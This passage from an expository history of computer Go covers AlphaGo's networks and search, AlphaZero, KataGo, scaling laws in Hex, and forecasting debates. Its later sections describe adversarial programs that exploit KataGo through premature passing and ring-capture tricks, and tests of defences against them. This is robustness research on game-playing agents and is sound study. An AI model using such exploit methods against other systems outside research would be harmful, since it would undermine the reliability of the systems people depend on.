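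One participant in yoyoma's thread thought that a tenfold increase in computing power alone might be worth a stone or two to a Monte Carlo program, or one to two years of progress at Bostrom's rate. The effect of hiring a team of researchers to look for better methods was much harder to estimate, because nobody had tried it in Go on that scale. Bostrom made his estimate conditional on the existing rate of improvement, so it did not account for such an effort. To include one, a forecaster would have had to estimate how likely a company was to take up Go and how many stones its researchers would gain, and the programs' past ranks contained almost no information about either.

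## AlphaGo, 2015 and 2016

DeepMind started with the task of predicting where a strong human player would move next, which several groups were already working on. A program that predicts well can search a handful of moves and mostly ignore the rest.

### Networks that predicted expert moves

In December 2014, two groups published results from deep convolutional networks, a type of neural network that had recently made large gains in image recognition. Each network treats the board as a 19×19 picture with several channels, which record features such as the colour of each stone and how many liberties its group has. The first layer slides small filters across the board, and each filter responds to a particular local arrangement of stones. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer gives every point a probability that an expert would play there. For each position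 in the training data, the program adjusts the network's weights to make the move that a human played slightly more probable.

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network for about four days on a single graphics processor (GPU). It predicted 41.1% of moves in professional games and 44.4% in games between strong players on KGS, where the best earlier method had reached about 41%. Earlier predictors had played weakly, but this network won 85% to 91% of its games against GNU Go and 12% to 14% against Fuego by playing its most probable move each time, without looking ahead. Clark and Storkey estimated its strength at 4 to 5 kyu.

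The other group included researchers at DeepMind. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on KGS games and tested how well each one played without search.

| Layers | Filters per layer | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
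| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Aja Huang, one of the researchers and an amateur 6 dan, predicted about 52% of the moves. The ten moves that the largest network ranked highest included the expert's choice 94% of the time. A program that considered only those ten would have 10^8 lines to examine at eight plies, compared with 1.5 × 10^19 for all 250 legal moves. However, it would miss the expert's move about once in every 17 positions.

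Without search, this network was about as strong as Pachi with 10,000 playouts per move, but it won only 11% of its games against Pachi with 100,000. Maddison and colleagues then combined the network with Monte Carlo tree search. With 100,000 playouts per move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes Darkforest, a Facebook program whose network was trained to predict the next few moves instead of only one. The network predicted the next move correctly 57.1% of the time, and its best version won 73% of games against Pachi running 100,000 playouts. On KGS it held 3 dan without search. A version with tree search and 44 GPUs held 5 dan, and a larger one came third in the January 2016 KGS tournament after a timing bug made it lose a game it was winning against Zen.

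Darkforest's weaknesses were nearly the opposite of a chess program's. It judged the whole board well but sometimes lost a large group in a capturing race or missed a ladder, so Tian and Zhu added a separate search for ladders. Tree search helped, but it examined only the network's top three or five moves, and the one move that would save a group was not always among them.

### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

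AlphaGo uses a policy network, which gives each move a probability, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three main stages of training.

DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves, using about 28 million positions from KGS games between players of 6 to 9 dan. This took three weeks on 50 GPUs. DeepMind also trained a much simpler policy to choose moves in playouts. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves but took 2 microseconds per move, making it about 1,500 times faster than the network.

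The policy network is best known for predicting 57.0% of human moves. That figure came from a large version that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. It took 55 milliseconds per position, which was too slow for a search. AlphaGo used a version that predicted 55.4% and took about 5 milliseconds. When the researchers put the more accurate version into the search instead, AlphaGo won only 5% of games against the program with the faster version.

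In the second stage, a copy of the policy network played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves it had chosen slightly more probable in those positions after a win and less probable after a loss. This method, reinforcement learning, rewards winning instead of matching human moves. The new network beat the original in over 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move while the network did no search.

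The third stage trained the value network to predict the winner of games that the improved policy network played against itself. The researchers first trained it on all the positions from human games. Because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, the network memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers solved this by generating 30 million new games and taking one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

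The value network gave Go programs the fast evaluation function they had lacked. It was nearly as accurate as playing out a position many times with the improved policy network, and it used 15,000 times less computation. It learned from games how to judge positions, but the researchers also supplied some Go knowledge, including the result of a ladder search at each point, so AlphaGo did not have to learn to read ladders from scratch.

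### How the networks guided the search

AlphaGo's search follows the usual four steps of Monte Carlo tree search, but it uses the policy network in selection and the value network in evaluation. At each position in the tree, it selects the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, N is the number of simulations through the position, and n is the number that continued with this move. The constant c was 5. The second term is again a bonus for exploration, but its size now depends on how plausible the move looks.

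Take a position with 100 visits, and treat the average result of an untried move as 0.

| Move | Probability P | Times tried | Average result Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.20 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.15 | 10 | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The program chooses A, which scores slightly higher than C. Under the UCT rule it would have to try D first, because the bonus for an untried move is infinite. Here D's bonus will not reach 0.5 until the program has visited the position 40,000 times. The program therefore ignores most of the 250 legal moves without ruling any out permanently.

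At the end of the path through the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways and combines the results:

V = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z.

AlphaGo scores a position as V = (1 − λ)v + λz, where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of a single fast playout. The match version set λ to 0.5, which gives v and z equal weight. If the value network rates a position at 0.4 and the playout ends in a loss, V is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. The program includes V in the average value of each move on the path to that position, and when time runs out it plays the move with the most visits.

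The original policy network, trained on human games, worked better for the probabilities P than the stronger network that had learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans choose from a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network had learned to concentrate on a single best move. A search needs good alternatives in case the first choice fails.

### The matches

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the reigning European champion, played AlphaGo in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first by 2.5 points and the rest by resignation. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games played with much less thinking time.

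DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, along with a match against Lee Sedol. Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. He and Schaeffer still expected Lee to win. Their prediction was reasonable on the published evidence, because Fan was far below the top professionals, but DeepMind had five months between the two matches to improve the program.

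Tens of millions of people watched online as AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, according to Taylor's *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* (2016). Lee won only the fourth game. AI Impacts notes that a later version played a three-game match in May 2017 against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. AlphaGo won 3–0, according to a University of Alberta timeline.

### Ratings against earlier programs

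Silver and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, with up to five seconds per move. They tied the programs' ratings to Fan Hui's published rating of 2,908. They estimated that a 230-point gap, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning, corresponded to about one amateur rank on KGS.

| Player | CPUs | GPUs | KGS rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | – | 3,140 |
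| Fan Hui | – | – | – | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | – | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 6 dan | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | – | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| Pachi | 16 | – | 2 dan | 1,298 |
| Fuego | 16 | – | – | 1,148 |
| GNU Go | 1 | – | 5 kyu | 431 |

Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. White kept its komi of 7.5 points, so the handicap was worth about three free moves instead of the usual three and a half. These results put AlphaGo about four ranks above both programs, as did the gap in their ratings. On a single machine, AlphaGo could now give the strongest earlier programs roughly the handicap that top professionals had been giving them since 2012.

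The researchers then rated versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. In versions without the policy network, a simpler pattern-based rule supplied the move probabilities.

| Parts in use | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Value network | 1,655 |
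| Policy network, without search | 1,517 |
| Playouts | 1,457 |

Removing the policy network lowered the program's rating by 813 points, removing playouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. The individual ratings are rough. In direct games, the version without the value network beat the version without playouts 61% of the time, although the difference in their ratings implies 80%.

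The mixture probably did so well because playouts and the value network make different errors. The value network approximates the result of a game between strong players, while a playout gives the exact score of a game between weak ones. A value network trained on stronger games can therefore correct the evaluation of some fights that playouts regularly get wrong.

Without either network, AlphaGo was about 470 Elo points weaker than Crazy Stone, even though it ran on more processors. Its lead over its rivals therefore came from the networks, not from an unusually good Monte Carlo program of the older kind.

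### How strength rose with hardware

AlphaGo also became much stronger with more hardware. The next table gives its ratings in a separate test with two seconds per move.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The range is 987 points, or more than four amateur ranks. More than half of it came from the second GPU. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, with 40 times as many CPUs, added only 278 points, or about 54 for each doubling of GPUs. AlphaGo therefore had diminishing returns from hardware too, but it had reached professional level before they became severe.

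### Fewer positions than Deep Blue

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. A rough calculation gives a similar ratio. If the policy network takes 3 to 5 milliseconds per position, AlphaGo's 176 GPUs could process between 35,000 and 59,000 positions a second. Deep Blue searched 200 million a second, 3,400 to 5,700 times as many. Hsu's proposed Go machine would have searched 2 × 10^14 a second, at least three billion times as many as AlphaGo. The AlphaGo figures exclude positions it passed through in its playouts, which it did not evaluate individually.

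AlphaGo examined fewer positions than a brute-force search would, but it still needed a lot of computing. The 12-layer network of Maddison and colleagues had 630 million connections, each requiring a multiplication for every position, and AlphaGo's policy network was larger. At 35,000 positions a second, even the smaller network would need 2.2 × 10^13 multiplications a second. AlphaGo therefore depended on fast hardware, as Hsu had expected of a champion program, but it used the speed to judge each position better rather than to examine more positions. A forecast that converted computing power into positions per second would not have accounted for this use.

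In *AlphaGo*, their announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2016) still attributed Go's difficulty to its size. They wrote that brute-force methods "don't have a chance in Go" because its search space is more than a googol (10^100) times larger than that of chess. AlphaGo's results showed that a program could reach professional level while examining a tiny part of the tree, but whether brute force could also succeed remained untested because nobody had built Hsu's machine.

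In the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), one expert rated AlphaGo a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue. The expert still ranked Deep Blue higher for performance because it had beaten the best human player, which AlphaGo had not done before its match with Lee.

### Brundage's case for hardware, people and data

In February 2016, Brundage argued that people should be slightly less impressed by AlphaGo once they allowed for the resources behind it. He was applying an idea from his *Modeling progress in AI* (2015), which suggests ways to account for hardware, algorithms and human effort when measuring progress. In his view, comparing the largest version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixed up the best that a small team could do with modest computers and the best that a large team could do with a great many computers.

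His main evidence was that the same algorithm was rated as an amateur at AlphaGo's lowest hardware settings and as a professional at its highest. He thought that if DeepMind had done the project 10 or 20 years later, faster machines might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman in a single step. Ten or 20 years earlier, the same algorithm would probably have fallen short. Hardware trends could therefore have helped a forecaster predict when AlphaGo would become feasible, but only if the forecaster already knew how AlphaGo would work.

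The ratings partly support him. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only 252 points above Crazy Stone, and more hardware supplied the other 987 points of the largest version's lead. This comparison is rough because the two programs' ratings come from tests with different time limits. But Crazy Stone could not have gained as much from the same machines. It didn't use GPUs, and going from 32 CPUs to 1,920 is about six doublings. At 60 points per doubling, which is what MoGo gained on the full board at its highest setting, Crazy Stone would have gained about 350 points and still been nearly 900 behind. AlphaGo gained so much from hardware because its networks could use it, so the jump can't be divided neatly between hardware and methods.

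Brundage proposed Darkforest on equivalent hardware as the best comparison. Nobody ran that test, but the published versions suggest that GPUs and a good move predictor were not enough to match AlphaGo. Darkforest used 44 GPUs, more than five times as many as AlphaGo on one machine, and its network predicted human moves at least as accurately. It still held only 5 dan on KGS, while AlphaGo was about four ranks stronger than programs that held 6 dan. AlphaGo had more CPUs, but it also had a value network and used its policy network's probabilities throughout the search, whereas Darkforest used its own network's probabilities only to shortlist moves.

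Data explains less of the difference. Brundage thought that AlphaGo's large collection of human games might have helped it, and it surely did. But Tian and Zhu used a public collection of about 170,000 KGS games, slightly more than AlphaGo's 160,000. Human games therefore help explain why both programs became strong, but not why AlphaGo was so much stronger.

He also pointed to the size of the team. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who had years of experience with computer Go, while Facebook had one or two people on Darkforest. This seems a good explanation for why DeepMind found the missing methods first. It is compatible with the explanation that better methods led to AlphaGo's success, because the team developed those methods.

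Brundage's last adjustment is to the starting point, because the programs in DeepMind's rating table were not the strongest by the time it appeared. Zen briefly held 7 dan in January 2016, and Darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months. Neural networks were already improving other programs, so AlphaGo's lead was smaller than the table shows, though still several ranks.

### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

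Silver and colleagues write that people had believed such a win to be at least a decade away, citing works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A forecast of "at least a decade" made in 2000 or 2002 would have been correct. Only the 2014 work, Levinovitz's Wired article with Coulom's guess of ten years, is recent enough to be evidence that the win came sooner than expected. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts and thought the claim that the win was far off rested on a few selected opinions.

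The programs' results are a better test. The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrived, compared with the previous rate of progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes an invented technology that stands at 600 units and improves by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The group counts anything over ten years as substantial and over a hundred as large. It found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but it had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain them. It found none in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, and it did not include Go among its case studies.

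Judging by handicap games, the best programs before AlphaGo were about 3.5 stones short of a 9-dan professional. DeepMind's ratings give a larger jump of about 5.3 ranks, or 5.3 stones, based on the 1,211 points between Crazy Stone and the largest AlphaGo in the tournament. The table shows how many years of progress each jump represents at three past rates.

| Past rate of progress | Jump of 3.5 stones | Jump of 5.3 stones |
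|---|---|---|
| 1.5 stones a year (2008 to 2012) | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.8 stones a year (1991 to 2012) | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 0.4 stones a year (1997 to 2008) | 8.8 years | 13 years |

AlphaGo made this progress within about a year of the programs it overtook, so it arrived roughly one to twelve years early. The estimate passes the ten-year threshold only with the larger jump and the slowest rate of progress. Extrapolating the flat trend from 2012 to 2015 puts no upper limit on how early AlphaGo was. But at the average rate from 1991 to 2012, programs would have reached parity in 2016. By that measure, AlphaGo only returned programs to the old trend after three years of stagnation.

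Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance." He warns against assuming that a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs will have 95% of the final system's ability. Playing strength need not improve smoothly, even though the techniques behind it may seem to accumulate smoothly.

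Other observers agreed that the technology was not very new. In a Wired article excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016), Bostrom called it "very much continuous" with the work of the preceding years. The machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio told Scientific American that the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined the ingredients. Removing any one of AlphaGo's three main parts weakened it by two to three and a half ranks, which also fits Yudkowsky's argument. Darkforest had most of the same ingredients and was no stronger than programs without them.

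Yudkowsky and Brundage disagree largely over which trend to extend. Yudkowsky looks at playing strength alone, while Brundage adjusts for the people and machines involved. Brundage accepted that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the unadjusted trend, but did not think it was obviously ahead of the adjusted one. His adjustment is useful for judging how good AlphaGo's methods were, but it was less useful for forecasting a date, because the size of DeepMind's effort was not yet known.

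Issawiki also raises the question of whether progress was abrupt inside DeepMind. If the company had tried many designs, each slightly better than the last, progress would have looked abrupt only to outsiders. The published results allow a rough estimate of the program's improvement. The network of December 2014 won 11% of its games against Pachi, and with search added it beat the version without search 87% of the time. These results put the combined program at about 1,250 on DeepMind's scale, and probably lower, since games against a program's own earlier version tend to exaggerate gains. AlphaGo on a single machine reached 2,890 by the time of the Fan Hui match in October 2015. DeepMind's program therefore improved by at least 1,600 points, or seven ranks, in about ten months. Progress inside the company was also very fast, but results from two dates aren't enough to tell whether it came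 in one step or many.

According to Issawiki, the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the speed of AI progress with Yudkowsky, would not be troubled even by a jump within DeepMind, because Go is one narrow skill and a jump in one skill is weak evidence about systems that must do many things well. Another question on the wiki is whether Go would have jumped if there had been money in it. Little effort had gone into Go programs, so one company could easily multiply it. A newcomer can't do that so easily in a field where large companies already compete, and its rivals are likely to have found some of the intermediate steps. This would explain why a jump was more likely in Go than elsewhere, but it only partly answers Yudkowsky, because a well-funded field can also lack one crucial ingredient until somebody finds it.

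## Go programs after AlphaGo

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 176 GPUs to choose its moves. Two years later, in October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a much stronger version that used one machine with four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) compares the hardware of each version and gives approximate ratings of playing strength.

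| Version | Hardware while playing | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Played Fan Hui, 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,100 |
| Played Lee Sedol, 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,700 |
| Master, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4 TPUs | Over 5,000 |

Silver and Hassabis attribute the reductions to better chips and, more recently, to better algorithms. But the table covers only search compute. Training AlphaGo Zero took far more, and the compute needed for training fell sharply only when other people worked on it.

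### Learning from self-play alone

AlphaGo was first trained on human games, but AlphaGo Zero used none. DeepMind also removed the playouts and the hand-made inputs, such as ladder results. A single network took the positions of the stones as input and produced both the move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. Its weights were random at first, so the program played its first games at random.

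Before each move, the program runs a tree search guided by the network. Because the search looks ahead, its choice is usually better than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the share of simulations the search gave each move, and its predicted result is closer to the actual one. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

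For each position, training tries to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the predicted result and z the actual one, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the search's share. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search spends 25%, 70% and 5% of its simulations on them. The second term is then about 1.10, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network also predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the first term adds 1.44.

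After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. According to AI Impacts, a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against Master, the version that had played Ke Jie. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

DeepMind then applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the training, which used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The Go run lasted 34 hours and produced 21 million games, with 800 simulations per move. The finished program beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

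The next table shows how long AlphaZero trained before it overtook a leading program in each game. The shogi count comes from the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

| Game | Positions | Program overtaken | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shogi | 10^71 | Elmo | Under 2 |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | Stockfish | 4 |
| Go | 2.08 × 10^170 | AlphaGo (Lee Sedol version) | 8 |

The three opponents were not equally strong, so these times don't rank the games by difficulty. Still, Go took twice as long as chess despite having more than 10^125 times as many positions.

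The chess result also bears on Hsu's claim that selective search never made progress in chess. AlphaZero searched selectively, examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, and in 100 games against Stockfish it won 28 and drew the rest. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helped, because Monte Carlo tree search averages over many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel out, while alpha-beta search carries the largest evaluation errors up to the root.

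OpenAI (2018) estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. OpenAI put AlexNet at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which makes AlphaGo Zero about 1,700, or 1.5 × 10^23 operations. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. A forecaster who looked only at the four TPUs on which the program played would have missed nearly all of this training compute.

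### What KataGo changed

Few researchers could afford the computing power to repeat AlphaZero's training. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero, needed 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street then wrote KataGo, which learned from self-play. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo passed ELF's final strength after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of what ELF used. KataGo also won 60% to 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF on equal hardware.

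Wu measured the value of his changes by removing them one at a time in two-day training runs. The factor for each change is how many times as long training took to reach the same strength without it.

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Mixing deep and shallow searches | 1.37 |
| Forcing the search to test unlikely moves, then leaving failed tests out of the training data | 1.25 |
| Giving the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 |
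| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Also predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs, such as ladders, and small endgame shortcuts | 1.55 |

The first change addresses a conflict in AlphaZero's training. A long game yields only one result, so the network needs many games to learn to judge positions, and shallow searches produce games faster. But it needs deep searches to learn to choose moves, because a shallow search rarely improves on the network's first choice of move. KataGo initially searched 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225 per turn. It learned only from the turns with the full search of 600.

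Predicting ownership helps because a win or loss does not show where a player went wrong. If the network misjudged one corner, the final ownership of the points there shows the error directly.

The factors multiply to about 9.1, with 3.6 from the four general changes and 2.6 from the two that rely on Go knowledge. A factor of more than five remains unexplained. Wu thought that several changes would have helped more in longer runs, and that differences in engineering also mattered. KataGo also started with a small network that, by his measure, needed about 1/24 as much computation per position as the final one.

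The cost of building a strong Go program has continued to fall for individuals. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the robotics researcher Eric Jang said that what once took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute. He credited AI coding tools and cheaper training, and put KataGo's reduction in training cost at 40-fold.

Recent research on efficiency mostly refines the same method. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) studies which positions self-play games should start from, since starting every game from an empty board is wasteful. Go-Exploit, an earlier program of this kind, learned 9×9 Go from fewer games than AlphaZero. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as its closest practical model but warns that KataGo's efficiency gains may not carry over, because a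 way of dividing compute that works well in long Go games may not suit chess.

### How cost grew with board size in Hex

KataGo shows how far the computation needed to learn one game can fall. The effect of a game's size is easier to measure in Hex, where players take turns placing stones and try to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 versions during training, played them against one another and compared the best with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

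Between random and perfect play, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board. A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore won about two-thirds of the games. Adding a row and column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones could also predict results on larger boards from curves fitted to smaller ones, and the error shrank quickly as he added boards to the fit.

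Board size was therefore a good predictor of the compute needed for perfect play, and far better than the number of positions. From 3×3 to 9×9, that compute grew by a factor of 7^6, or about 118,000. The number of ways to fill the board with stones and empty points grew from 3^9 to 3^81, a factor of about 2 × 10^34. A forecast that scaled compute in proportion to positions would have overestimated the compute for 9×9 by 29 orders of magnitude. The factor of seven was measured by training Go programs, and nobody could have worked it out from the rules.

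The growth rate also depends on the method, so an exhaustive solver or an alpha-beta program would have its own. Size can therefore be informative within one family of programs but mislead a forecaster who applies that family's growth rate to another.

Jones's perfect play is also a much higher standard than beating people. Reaching it on a 9×9 board took just under three hours on one GPU. If the factor of seven still held at 19×19, a much larger board than any he tested, reaching perfect play would take nearly 100,000 GPU-years.

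Jones also varied the amount of search after training. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute, until the search was down to a single position. This surprised him at first because search seemed to need much less compute than training. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. The same substitution of training for search, on a larger scale, helps explain how AlphaGo Zero could play on four TPUs. Hsu's forecast left this out because he counted only the computation done during the game.

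Later experiments showed similar regularities in other games, all far smaller than 19×19 Go. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) covers Connect Four and Pentago, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adds Oware and checkers, though in some of these games the pattern holds only over part of the range.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

By 2022 KataGo had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days and was far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

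The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. A simple rule against early passing stopped it. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the protected version, and this one exploited a much more serious weakness.

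| Simulations per move by KataGo | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move. Extra search helps KataGo, but it isn't a practical defence because at the last setting KataGo would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary lures KataGo into surrounding a small group with a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups. It usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and often changes its estimate only one move before it loses the ring. Humans see the danger easily, and amateurs beat the adversary.

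People can also use the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Jean-loup Gailly had done something similar to HandTalk in 1998, but HandTalk was a weak program, while KataGo could beat any professional.

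The attack took 2,223 GPU-days of compute, which is 14% of what KataGo had used by then but more than four times what was used in the 19-day run that first made KataGo superhuman. Other programs shared the weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training on either, and humans have used the ring attack against several other programs.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

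Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's self-play in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against a protected network using 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested newer versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

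Tseng and colleagues also tried two other defenses. For the first, they trained a defender against the latest adversary and then an adversary against the new defender, repeating this for nine rounds. The second was based on Wu's suggestion that convolutional networks learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails for large rings. They built a Go program around a vision transformer instead, because it can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program won two of three games against professionals.

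| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race | Ring, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
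| Arms race | Ring, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then can't recapture because that would repeat an earlier position. This revives a group that had been dead. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

Each defence required few resources to work against a fixed attack, and the newly trained ring attack nearly stopped working against the arms-race defender at 4,096 simulations. But the defenders learned to handle particular rings instead of rings in general. Changes in the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human, fooled them again.

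The transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does and may never need to learn about rings. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding faster ways to generate attacks, since the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences in the arms race. Nobody appears to have published a Go program that withstands newly trained adversaries. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis from December 2025, still cited the KataGo attack as evidence that strong agents can be tricked into serious blunders.

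### Whether these programs have mastered Go

The forecasts were mostly about beating the best humans, and the ring attack doesn't change when programs did that. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie lost under normal match conditions. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years, and none of them is known to have exploited the flaw. Researchers found it by training another program for thousands of GPU-days.

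Go programs make blunders that an ordinary player would avoid, so by that standard they have not mastered the game. Hut argued in 1997 that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every program within months of learning the game. That is no longer true in normal play, but a good player who has studied the ring attack can still beat much stronger programs.

The attack also shows a limit of Elo ratings. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, because under Elo a player who is expected to beat stronger opponents is also expected to beat weaker ones.

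A perfect player would need an answer to every move, including odd ones, but self-play mostly tests moves the program itself would consider. KataGo has arguably mastered Go as strong players play it, but it can still lose in positions that no strong player would create.

### Exact solutions of small boards

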